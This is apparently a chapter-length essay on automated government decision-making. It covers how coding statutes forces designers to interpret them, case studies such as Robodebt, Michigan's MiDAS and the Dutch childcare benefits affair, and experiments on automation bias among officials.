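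The council wanted designers to build five values of public law into these systems: lawfulness, procedural fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. It turned these values into 27 best-practice principles, and it wanted people to keep ultimate control of decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, a 2019 update of a guide based on the report, includes the council's view that a system is generally suitable for making decisions, as opposed to helping an official make them, only where no discretion is involved.

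The National Welfare Rights Network thought this conceded too much. It argued that no logic tree can cover every possibility in a discretionary decision, and concluded that rule-based systems did not belong in administrative decision-making. The premise is sound, but it mostly supports the council's position, and it is no reason to have a person calculate a pension by hand when the statute fixes the amount.

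The Department of Veterans' Affairs shows what agencies could gain from these systems. Its claims system guided officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. By the department's own estimate, 30 percent fewer officers decided 30 percent more claims, or about 86 percent more per officer, and decisions took 60 percent less time. McMillan also reports better consistency. The gains in speed do not show whether more veterans received the right amount.

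A new system often brought McMillan's office a surge of complaints, because testing had not revealed how it would behave. Some systems sent contradictory letters to the same address or recalculated a debt when someone entered new data. When a citizen's letter did not appear on the screen, officials tended to believe the citizen had never sent it. Still, McMillan thought the biggest single cause of complaints was the complexity of legislation and administration, not the quality of the staff. If he was right, agencies understandably turned to computers, but they also had to build all that complexity into the systems.

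Sixteen agencies worked together on the first edition of the guide, which appeared in 2007 with a checklist of 120 questions. The guide advises designers to record whether each rule comes from legislation, policy or office procedure, and to name the statute or manual that contains it. Rules from legislation take priority, and a designated policy owner should check that they match the statute and remain accurate when the law or its interpretation changes.

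This advice would have helped Ana. For rule 3, the designer could cite the section of the statute that sets the limit of 1,200, but for rule 2 he could cite at most an internal manual. A reviewer might then ask who decided that loans are income.

The council's distinction between decisions with and without discretion would have helped her less. The 2019 guide says that discretion usually exists where a statute offers a range of options, uses words such as "may", requires a broad judgment like whether someone is "fit and proper", or depends on the official being satisfied of something. "Monthly income" meets none of these descriptions. A designer could therefore classify the grant as free of discretion and automate it completely, but would still have to decide how to treat loans, because open texture requires a choice even where nobody has been given discretion.

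### What coding does to a law

The council did recognise this difficulty. According to *Computer says "no"* (Hogan-Doran, 2017), the council's 2004 report identified four areas where errors can arise in applying legislation. Relevant provisions may be scattered across one or several statutes, conditions and exceptions may fit together in complicated ways, terms may be hard to interpret, and a decision-maker may misuse a discretion. Officials face these problems too, but a designer often has to settle in advance questions that an official could leave open until they arose in a case.

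Sentence structure alone can force a programmer to choose between readings of a statute. Suppose a statute gives a heating supplement to residents "who are over 65 or disabled and live alone", and a married couple, both aged 70 and in good health, apply. They qualify by age if "live alone" applies only to disabled residents, but not if it applies to everyone. An official who sees mostly widows could work for years without noticing the ambiguity. A programmer should notice it, because the condition has to be grouped one way or the other before the program can run.

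A statute that says only "do not exceed 100 kilometres an hour" leaves the designer of a speed-camera program to settle questions such as how much to deduct for measurement error, and whether a driver who passes two cameras within a minute at 115 has committed one offence or two. The statute's wording allows either answer to the second question. A patrol officer would stop the driver once and write one ticket, but a program that issues a fine for every photograph would send him two unless someone had written a rule to combine them.

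Hogan-Doran quotes the Australian judge Melissa Perry, who pointed out that a program must keep up with changes in the law and also be able to apply earlier versions to cases covered by transitional provisions. If the municipality raises the limit to 1,300 in July, an application from June may still fall under the old limit. Simply replacing the number in rule 3 would then produce wrong decisions in some of the older cases.

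Turning a guideline into code can also make it more binding. Bovens and Zouridis explain in a note that Dutch policy rules do not have the force of general law. Such rules constrain officials in practice, but an official must still ask in every case whether to apply the policy or depart from it. If a designer codes the policy as an ordinary if-then rule and the agency issues decisions automatically, nobody considers whether to depart from it, so the policy works like legislation even though its text has not changed.

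Reusing data, Bing's other concern, can change the meaning of a word without anyone editing its definition. Bovens and Zouridis note that when a student grants office takes income data from the tax authorities, it is more efficient for both to use the same kind of income. Suppose Ana's municipality stopped reading bank statements and instead divided last year's taxable income by twelve. Her sister's loan might no longer count as income. But a neighbour who lost a well-paid job in January would be refused a grant, even though the statute bases it on this month's income. The municipality would describe the change as a new data connection, and the council might never vote on it.

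Better contact between drafters and designers could prevent some of these problems. A drafter who heard about the heating supplement could quickly fix the sentence. But Mariette Lokin found in 2018 that Dutch designers had little or no contact with the people who drafted the legislation, which suggests that drafters rarely heard such questions. Courts are poorly placed to correct these problems if, as Marlies van Eck concluded the same year, they often cannot obtain the decision rules in a form they can assess. The problem spreads when one agency's result becomes another's input, since the second agency may have no way to tell which reading of "income" produced the figure.

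### Do designers make law?

Designers' code can affect what people receive in very different ways, and "making law" is too broad a description for all of them. Some departures from a statute are errors, some choices are unavoidable interpretations, and some are policies that the designer had no authority to adopt.

An error is the easiest to recognise. If the statute limits the grant to people with an income "under 1,200" and the program also pays it at exactly 1,200, no reasonable reading of the statute supports the program. The designer has no more made law than a clerk who misreads a table. The agency should be able to find the error by comparing the program with the statute or running a few test cases at the limit, and it should then correct the program.

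With the loan, a fully automatic program has to interpret the statute, so it is unfair to criticise the designer merely for doing so. The better criticism is that he did it alone and left no record. The municipality could address this by having its lawyers choose an interpretation and write down their reasons. A court might still reject that interpretation, but this also happens to careful officials. Bovens and Zouridis do not explain how the designers understood the travel expenses rule, so their example could be a defensible interpretation that lost in court or a plain mistake.

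Unauthorised policy is more serious. It occurs when the program settles something that the law left to somebody else, or adds a condition that has no basis in the law. Suppose the grant statute allowed officials to waive the income limit in cases of hardship. A designer who defined hardship as debts above 5,000 would be making a policy that the council might adopt but he may not. If he left the waiver out because he could not code it, the program would have abolished the waiver, even if every remaining rule matched the statute. Anyone who checked the rule base line by line would miss this. To find it, a reviewer has to look for each provision of the statute in the program.

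The 2019 Australian guide warns against a milder version, in which the system narrows the choices of an official who is supposed to have discretion. It recommends an explicit on-screen statement when a question is for the official to judge. It leaves open whether an agency may automate a discretion that can only benefit a citizen, for example by automatically waiving the limit for everyone with debts above 5,000. That would do less harm than an automatic refusal, as long as people with smaller debts could still ask an official for a waiver.

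Rule 2 is hard to classify. Counting loans is a possible reading of "income", but if the designer chose it because it was easier to automate, he made a policy choice that saved staff time and disadvantaged people who borrow money. The council might have made the same choice, but it never had the opportunity.

None of this formally makes the designer a legislator. A court can reject his reading, as the Dutch court did with travel expenses, and the legislature can overrule it. Australian migration law treats a decision issued by a computer program as the minister's own, and keeps the arrangements for such programs under the minister's control. This makes it clear whom an applicant can hold responsible, but it does not ensure that the minister knows the rules.

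A coded interpretation can affect more people than most officials could. A questionable rule that affected just 1 percent of a year's first decisions on Dutch housing assistance would have settled more than 10,000 cases before anyone had to defend it. Individual officials also misinterpret statutes, but their colleagues may read the same provision differently, so some applicants are unaffected. Once someone discovers a problem in a coded rule, however, the agency can correct that one rule and search its records for everyone it affected. If a hundred officials had decided the cases, the agency would have to find out how each of them had interpreted the provision.

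Bovens and Zouridis proposed several ways to control the designers of these systems. Before new legislation took effect, a review would set out the policy choices involved in automating it, and parliament could then check and adjust how the law had been translated into software. An audit office or a separate supervisor could examine systems already in use. Hardship clauses would let citizens raise circumstances that the program had no rule for, and panels of users would help agencies find recurring problems. Bovens and Zouridis also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees and checklists online. Governments later took this idea further by publishing official code.

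A parliamentary review might well catch an omitted hardship waiver, because members would know they had voted for it. It would be less likely to catch rule 2, which looks like a technical detail unless someone thinks of loans. Applicants who have borrowed money have the best reason to think of them. Publishing the rules would let these applicants find the problem, but most would need a welfare organisation or an adviser to read a decision tree with them.

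## Programs that officials failed to correct, 2013 to 2026

Publishing a rule does little good if the people who can change it ignore the faults readers find in it. Between 2013 and 2026, several governments ran benefit programs that harmed large numbers of people through rules simple enough to explain in a sentence or two. Officials, lawyers or judges often noticed the fault long before anyone corrected it.

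### Income averaging in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used a program popularly known as Robodebt to claim back benefits. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that the program's official name changed several times. The program compared the income people had reported while on benefit with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not answer, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights under review.

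Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight in a shop for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her employer reports 16,900 dollars for the year, which the program divides by 26. It therefore assigns her an income of 650 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

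If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 (a simplified version of the Australian scale), the program calculates that the department overpaid her by 275 dollars a fortnight, or 3,575 dollars in all, even though she owes nothing. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to 3,932.50 dollars.

Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have done no harm here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the program would then have spread the 16,900 dollars over the 13 fortnights she worked. But employers only had to name the financial year. People who move on and off benefits also tend to have uneven earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on.

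The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compared the program with earlier practice. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the overview chapter of the inquiry's report (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). They looked through the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details of each payment. They seldom used averaging, and often only when the person agreed that it matched their real earnings. The new program was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff work as possible.

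The people who received the letters now had to do the officers' work. They needed payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. Designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so the woman in the example would have had to guess that her wages had been divided by 26.

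The Social Security Act required the department to establish and use actual fortnightly income. The program used averaging to estimate that income instead, which no reasonable reading of the Act supported. Rule 2 in Ana's program differs because it settled a question that the statute it applied had left open.

### What officials and lawyers knew

The idea came from the department's compliance branch, whose staff were under pressure to find savings. In June 2014 they wrote that the law was no obstacle, citing a section of the Act that allowed averaging only in specified circumstances. The rule had a legal source on record, as the Australian guide for designers advised, so it might have passed a checklist, but a lawyer who read the section would not have approved it.

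In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it. Human Services had also compared averaged debts with debts that officers had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The figure does not measure how large the differences were, but averaging so rarely produced the right amount that it could not prove what a person owed.

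In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, approved further work on it, including work on the legislation. By the time the proposal reached a Cabinet committee in March, it no longer mentioned averaging. It also stated, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change and that no legislation was needed. The committee approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

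A bill that openly authorized averaging would have had to change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament. Leaving averaging out of the proposal therefore kept the decision from parliament as well as from most of the Cabinet.

Staff who worked with the files noticed the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. She then took her concerns to her directors and, in January 2017, wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

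Officials could also have predicted from a 2015 pilot that the program would average most people's income, because about 60 percent of the people in the pilot did not respond to the department. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those the online version had dealt with.

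By then the method was public knowledge. Newspapers had run many reports of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain the averaging error. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about the averaging in 2017 but had thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly be doing it.

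Human Services reported that about 80 percent of its first letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 percent its error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because a false debt like the shop worker's would have counted among the 80 percent.

### Why the checks did not work

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had helped produce the guide on automated decisions, had a good chance to end the program when he opened an investigation in January 2017. But Social Services at first withheld its lawyers' 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for it, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

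In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but concluded that the program's business rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. Ministers cited this report for the next two years as proof that the program was lawful. Although the Ombudsman's office was independent and had inspected the rules, it missed the legal fault because it relied on the departments to tell it what the law required. In 2019 the Ombudsman planned to raise the question of legality in a second report, but removed that part after the new head of Human Services objected that it might influence a court case.

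Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did compare averaging with the Act, and they cancelled debts in 2016 and 2017 because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services did not appeal. It used other evidence to correct the debt in each of those cases and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people who later received the same kind of demand would probably never hear of them.

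Returning some of the work to officials did not help either. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the program could calculate a debt by averaging, but averaging was still part of roughly 52 to 66 percent of the debts in the financial years from 2017 to 2020. The first version, in 2015, had also relied on staff, but they divided by 26 just as the computer did and so got the same results.

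In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in a draft, that the practice was unlawful. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version. The following year two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

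Almost two months later, on 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It then settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not prove her debt.

### Refunds, compensation and findings of corruption

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A class action settlement in 2022 paid out another A$112 million. The lawyers later argued that this was too little given the evidence the royal commission had uncovered, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. It adds A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

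The program affected an estimated 450,000 people, and about 125,000 of them registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The judge, Jonathan Beach, criticised officials for being insulated from the consequences of their actions. He also thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

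Under the terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government does not admit liability. The settlement excludes people whose debts were based only on income information they supplied in response to a letter, even though they may have spent weeks looking for old payslips. Most people who qualify can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Services Australia reports that the first fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and that assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the program started.

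The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford*, the latter's report of March 2026, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found that the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the other evidence was insufficient.

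Both findings concern what officials told other officials. Nobody faced such a finding for writing the averaging rule, and the royal commission saw no evidence that the two men who first proposed it knew in June 2014 that it was unlawful. Mistakes of this kind are common, but this rule stayed in use for four years because better-informed colleagues kept silent.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body audit automatic decisions. It also recommended that tribunals publish first-instance social security decisions that contain significant legal conclusions, and that the government bring back the Administrative Review Council, which had studied automated decisions in 2004. Publishing the rules would probably have made little difference after January 2017, because newspapers had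 already reported the use of income averaging. Publishing the tribunal's decisions might have helped more, since other recipients could have used them.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan used a similar calculation two years before Australia did. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private contractors had helped build. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers reported. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the program could spread them over every week of the quarter, including weeks when the claimant had no work.

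MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also issued findings of fraud. It sent each claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not reply within about ten days, MiDAS could issue the finding with no official involved. She then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

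Fraud normally requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unopened message shows it. MiDAS's designers had treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud. Missing information always counted against the claimant in MiDAS, whereas it sometimes helped the individual in the nationality program.

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings of fraud in 2015, after claimants' lawyers complained and a federal lawsuit began. It then reviewed 22,427 of these findings and found that 93 percent were wrong. In a second review, of about 31,000 findings in which an official had played some part, 44 percent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates is not an exact measure of the officials' effect. Together, the reviews imply more than 34,000 false findings.

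Claimants could hardly have found the fault themselves, because they didn't see the program or, in many cases, the facts behind the accusation. The agency and its contractors could have found it by checking a few dozen cases by hand. In 2022, long after some claimants had gone bankrupt, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

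### Two paydays in one month in Britain

The mistake in the British program for Universal Credit, a monthly benefit for people with low incomes, was of a different kind, because the program followed the law. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that depends on the date of her claim. Under the 2013 regulations, her earnings for the period are the wages she receives in it. The program takes these figures from the payroll data that employers send to the tax authority.

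For example, a single mother might earn £1,000 a month after tax, paid on the last working day, and have a period that runs from the 30th of one month to the 29th of the next. In 2020 she receives her July wages on Friday 31 July. The last day of August is a bank holiday Monday, so her August wages arrive on Friday 28 August. Both payments fall in the period from 30 July to 29 August, and the program counts her income as £2,000. Her September wages arrive on the 30th, the day after the next period ends, so the program counts no income for that period.

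This costs her money even though her benefit goes up again in the second month. A parent who received help with rent could earn £292 a month before the benefit began to fall, and then lost 63 pence for each further pound. In two normal months she would lose 0.63 × 708 twice, or £892.08. With both wage payments in one period she loses 0.63 × 1,708, or £1,076.04. She loses £183.96 more because she cannot use the £292 allowance in a month without wages. She must also get through a month on a much smaller benefit payment, which she may not have expected.

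Four single mothers, including Danielle Johnson, took the Department for Work and Pensions to court. In January 2019 the High Court ruled in their favour, holding that the department had misread the regulations. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal also ruled in their favour, but on different grounds. It held that the department had read the regulations correctly and that the minister had acted irrationally by refusing to change them for people in this position.

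The department had argued that an exception would be expensive and complicate a system designed to run automatically. The court accepted that these concerns mattered, but the problem was narrow and predictable, and it affected tens of thousands of people through no choice of their own. In November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that one of the two payments could count towards a different period.

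Someone who checked this program against the regulations would have approved it. The rule was public, and anyone with a calendar could easily have foreseen the mistake. The minister could have changed the rule at any time, but the system designers could not lawfully have changed it alone. The ruling is limited, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument from Sharon Pantellerisco, who was paid every four weeks and therefore fell under a cap on benefits in most months of the year.

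### Bank deposits in South Africa

Refusals very like Ana's happened across South Africa. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as temporary help for the poorest people, and now pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the social security agency automatically checked bank accounts and government databases to test their income.

In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains the case that followed. The bank check treated any deposit as a sign of income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to somebody else. Some of the databases were out of date and probably showed jobs that people no longer had. Applicants could appeal, but only online.

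In Daily Maverick, two staff members of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies describe an unemployed applicant who collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral. The program rejects her because of the deposits and gives her no chance to explain them. Their centre represented an organisation that supported the challenge in court, so they are not neutral, but their example doesn't depend on unusual circumstances. They also give the examples of transfers within a household and contributions to a *stokvel*, a savings club. Where many people have no bank account, someone who has one will often receive money for others.

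The regulations were public, and even a non-expert could see that a deposit may not be income. The responsible minister could have changed the test or let applicants explain a payment. Instead, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automatic bank and database checks. The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends such an order, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

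Nobody knows how many people the bank check wrongly excluded. Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. He attributes the fall to the new application process. But the income limit also changed in 2022, and some people may have been unable to apply online or have given up, so only part of the fall can be due to the bank check. Measuring that part would require interviewing a sample of rejected applicants about the money in their accounts.

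The fall also let the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand, which gave it little reason to look for such a sample.

### Missing return journeys in Britain

In 2025 HMRC, the UK tax authority, began using border records to find parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. If the records showed a parent leaving the country but not returning, HMRC suspended the payments and asked her to prove that she still lived in the UK. Families in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin, so UK records don't show their return.

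Some parents had never left the country. Polish Express, a Polish-language news site that draws on The Guardian's reporting, describes one who missed a flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. It cites The Guardian's totals, which show that 17,048 of 23,794 parents (about 72 percent) had been entitled to the money all along, just over 1,100 had not, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. The authority expected the scheme to save £350 million over five years.

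During its trial of the scheme, the authority had also checked payroll records, which would show whether a parent was still working in Britain, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. After the press reported the errors in the autumn of 2025, the authority apologised, restored the check and agreed to give parents time to respond before it stopped a payment. The correction came much faster than in Australia, perhaps because the mistake was embarrassing and nobody had spent years defending it.

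### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from decisions that officials and judges made themselves. A computer also played a part, and people often mention the affair together with Robodebt as another case of innocent families being accused by computer.

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and have to show later that they were entitled to it. For years the tax authority demanded the whole sum back if a parent could not prove a small part of her costs. A mother who had received 10,000 euros and failed to pay 300 euros of her own contribution might have to return all 10,000. The authority believed that the statute required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate,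 although parliament had not changed the relevant text.

Officials made this strict rule worse by treating entire groups of parents as fraud suspects because they used the same childcare agency. They stopped these parents' allowances and often refused them a payment plan. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated parents in one such investigation wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, which became public only in 2020.

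The authority used the computer mainly to select applications for review. From 2013, a model trained on past applications gave each new one a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that using this factor was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

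Unlike Robodebt, this model was unreadable. An official who saw a high score could not trace the reason for it, and might well assume that something was wrong with the application. But the model only chose whom to check. The demand for 10,000 euros followed from a legal rule that every official could read, and many parents whom the model had not selected also received such a demand.

The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. Persistent lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed it, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed. The cabinet resigned the following month. A better program would have spared some parents from suspicion, but the authority would still have demanded the same things from those it examined.

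### Who could read the rules, and who had a reason to change them

The officials who used these programs could have understood all of them except the Dutch risk model by reading the rules. Claimants and their lawyers could not inspect MiDAS, but the agency could have asked its contractors how the program reached a finding. Averaging, the treatment of two paydays, the bank check and the missing return journey are simple enough for a newspaper to explain.

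Transparency still matters. People inside the government could read the Robodebt rule but had little reason to doubt it. The people who received the demands knew what they had earned, but they never saw the rule and could not tell how the department had calculated the debts. Many paid money they did not owe. If the letter to the shop worker had stated that the department assumed she earned 650 dollars in each fortnight, she could have answered that she had no job for half the year.

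Officials also had a budgetary reason not to correct the programs. The Australian government had entered the savings in its budget before the program ran, and the British tax authority had a target of £350 million. Anyone who corrected the rule would have had to explain a shortfall. In Australia, the royal commission described officials who were afraid to deliver bad news. Budget pressure explains the Universal Credit case less well, since the department mainly wanted to avoid making exceptions to an automatic process.

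These cases are well known because the correction came late and from outside, so they cannot show how often officials fail to correct a program. If an official notices a bad rule in its first week and a designer removes it, no inquiry follows and nobody writes about it. As Ombudsman, McMillan saw that new systems often caused a surge of complaints, which suggests that many such faults appear early and that agencies repair some of them.

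The cases show how an agency can answer every complaint and still keep the rule. Human Services obeyed the tribunal each time it lost, and it recalculated Masterton's debt as soon as she sued. To the person concerned, this looks like a correction. Only someone who can see many cases together, or a judge who rules on the method before the agency settles, can find out that the agency will repeat the mistake in its next letter.

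## What experiments show about people who check a computer's answer

An official who reads every answer before the letter goes out might catch a bad rule early, but only if she notices that something is wrong and acts on it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, first with expert systems and later mostly with the kind of forecasts that trained models produce.

Researchers have found that people sometimes follow a computer's answer even against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. They have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment even when clear evidence shows that the computer is more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child protection staff in Pennsylvania, points out that both tendencies make decisions worse. An agency therefore can't solve the problem just by telling its officials to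 trust the program less.

### Wrong advice from an expert system

In the late 1990s Jaap Dijkstra, a researcher in Groningen, the Netherlands, studied why people accept advice from expert systems. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 participants considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice took the form of if-then rules and supposedly came from an expert system.

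This is a problem for the idea that a trace protects people. An official who reads that 900 + 400 = 1,300, and that 1,300 is not under 1,200, may conclude that Ana's case is simple. The layout doesn't show that someone had to decide what income means. But the experiment measured opinions about advice, and someone can think a computer is objective and still reject its answer.

A later experiment, reported in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), tested whether people would accept wrong advice. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system's incorrect advice every time, and the other 35 disagreed at least once. If everyone judged the same number of cases, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The share may be much higher, because some of the 35 may have disagreed only once.

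People who always agreed with the expert system's advice experienced less mental effort, found the cases easier and did worse on recall questions. Dijkstra explained this with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh an argument and sometimes rely on a shortcut, such as trust in whoever makes it. He concluded that the people who agreed had hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system.

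The memory questions support him, since someone who had read the advice carefully and found it convincing should have remembered it. But the participants' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in. Boredom may have made some of them both agree and forget, so the result doesn't prove that officials would disagree more if their agency made them read more. Case officers also differ from most people in an experiment. They know the statute, which should help, but they have also seen the program give the right answer hundreds of times.

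### Officials with a real program

Some evidence comes from an office where officials used a rule-based program every day. *Expert system support and juridical quality* (Groothuis and Svensson, 2000) first reported the study of 30 general assistance decisions in a Dutch municipality, which found 25 errors. The officials had used the program for all 30 decisions, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. It compares tasks within the decisions by whether the program supported them fully, partly or not at all.

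Of the 16 errors in partly supported tasks, 11 concerned the wording of the decision. The program had drafted incomplete reasons, or a calculation that nobody could follow because important steps were missing. In each case the official could have corrected the draft in a word processor before printing it, but did not. Groothuis went through every error with the manager of the department, who agreed that there had been errors, so she was not simply applying a stricter standard than the office itself.

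Groothuis counted errors and not tasks, so the counts do not show whether partial support was better or worse than none. Only eight errors occurred in tasks that the program did not support, but if the officials performed three times as many partly supported tasks as unsupported ones, they did better with partial support. The 11 texts are more informative, because they show that officials may leave a faulty draft alone even when correcting it takes only some typing.

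De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002), in *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, asked how a program with sound rules and reasoning could still lead to wrong decisions. From earlier studies they identified five possible causes, all in the interaction between the program and its user, so comparing every rule with the statute would not remove them. They then used this list to look for risks in how a Dutch municipality processed income support claims.

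Results were more favourable for Tessec, an earlier expert system from the 1980s for the same Dutch statute on general assistance. According to Svensson (2002), several studies showed that it could improve officials' decisions. Municipalities did not adopt Tessec, but they later made wide use of the very similar MR systems, which apparently include the program in Groothuis's study. Svensson attributes the difference to a change in attitudes towards the role of legislation. If he is right, the favourable tests had little influence on what municipalities bought.

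The good results for Tessec and the 25 errors may both be correct, because officials without any program might have made 40 errors in the same 30 decisions. Groothuis also notes that earlier experiments with legal expert systems took place in laboratories, where participants probably had fewer interruptions and no pile of other files.

### A computer's advice compared with a person's

Many later experiments have tested whether people follow a computer more readily than they would follow a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that ordinary people often do. Participants made a numerical estimate about something they saw, or forecast the popularity of songs or romantic attraction, and they relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Other researchers, asked to predict the result, expected the opposite.

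The effect weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of someone else's. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. The Dutch officials who left faulty drafts alone did not resist the program in this way, even though case officers, like these professionals, have experience and opinions of their own. Perhaps people defend their judgment more strongly when making a forecast than when finishing a letter, but neither study tested that.

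In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that tested the question in settings closer to government work. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias.

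The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In a benefits office, selective adherence could lead officials to correct a program's mistakes for some applicants and let the same mistakes stand for others.

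Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants for their third experiment. These participants did not favour the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but without an earlier experiment for comparison, it is unclear whether their behaviour had changed.

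Their finding on automation bias concerns only whether people defer more to a computer than to a human expert. Someone who accepts wrong advice from both would not count as biased towards the computer, but she would still send Ana a wrong refusal. Dijkstra's 36 participants show automation bias in the ordinary sense of following a computer's wrong answer, whether or not they would have followed a person's.

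*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a more recent study, compares automation bias and algorithm aversion among future army officers at the United States Military Academy with the same tendencies in the general public. Any difference could come from military training, but the academy also selects its cadets, so they might have differed from the public before they began training.

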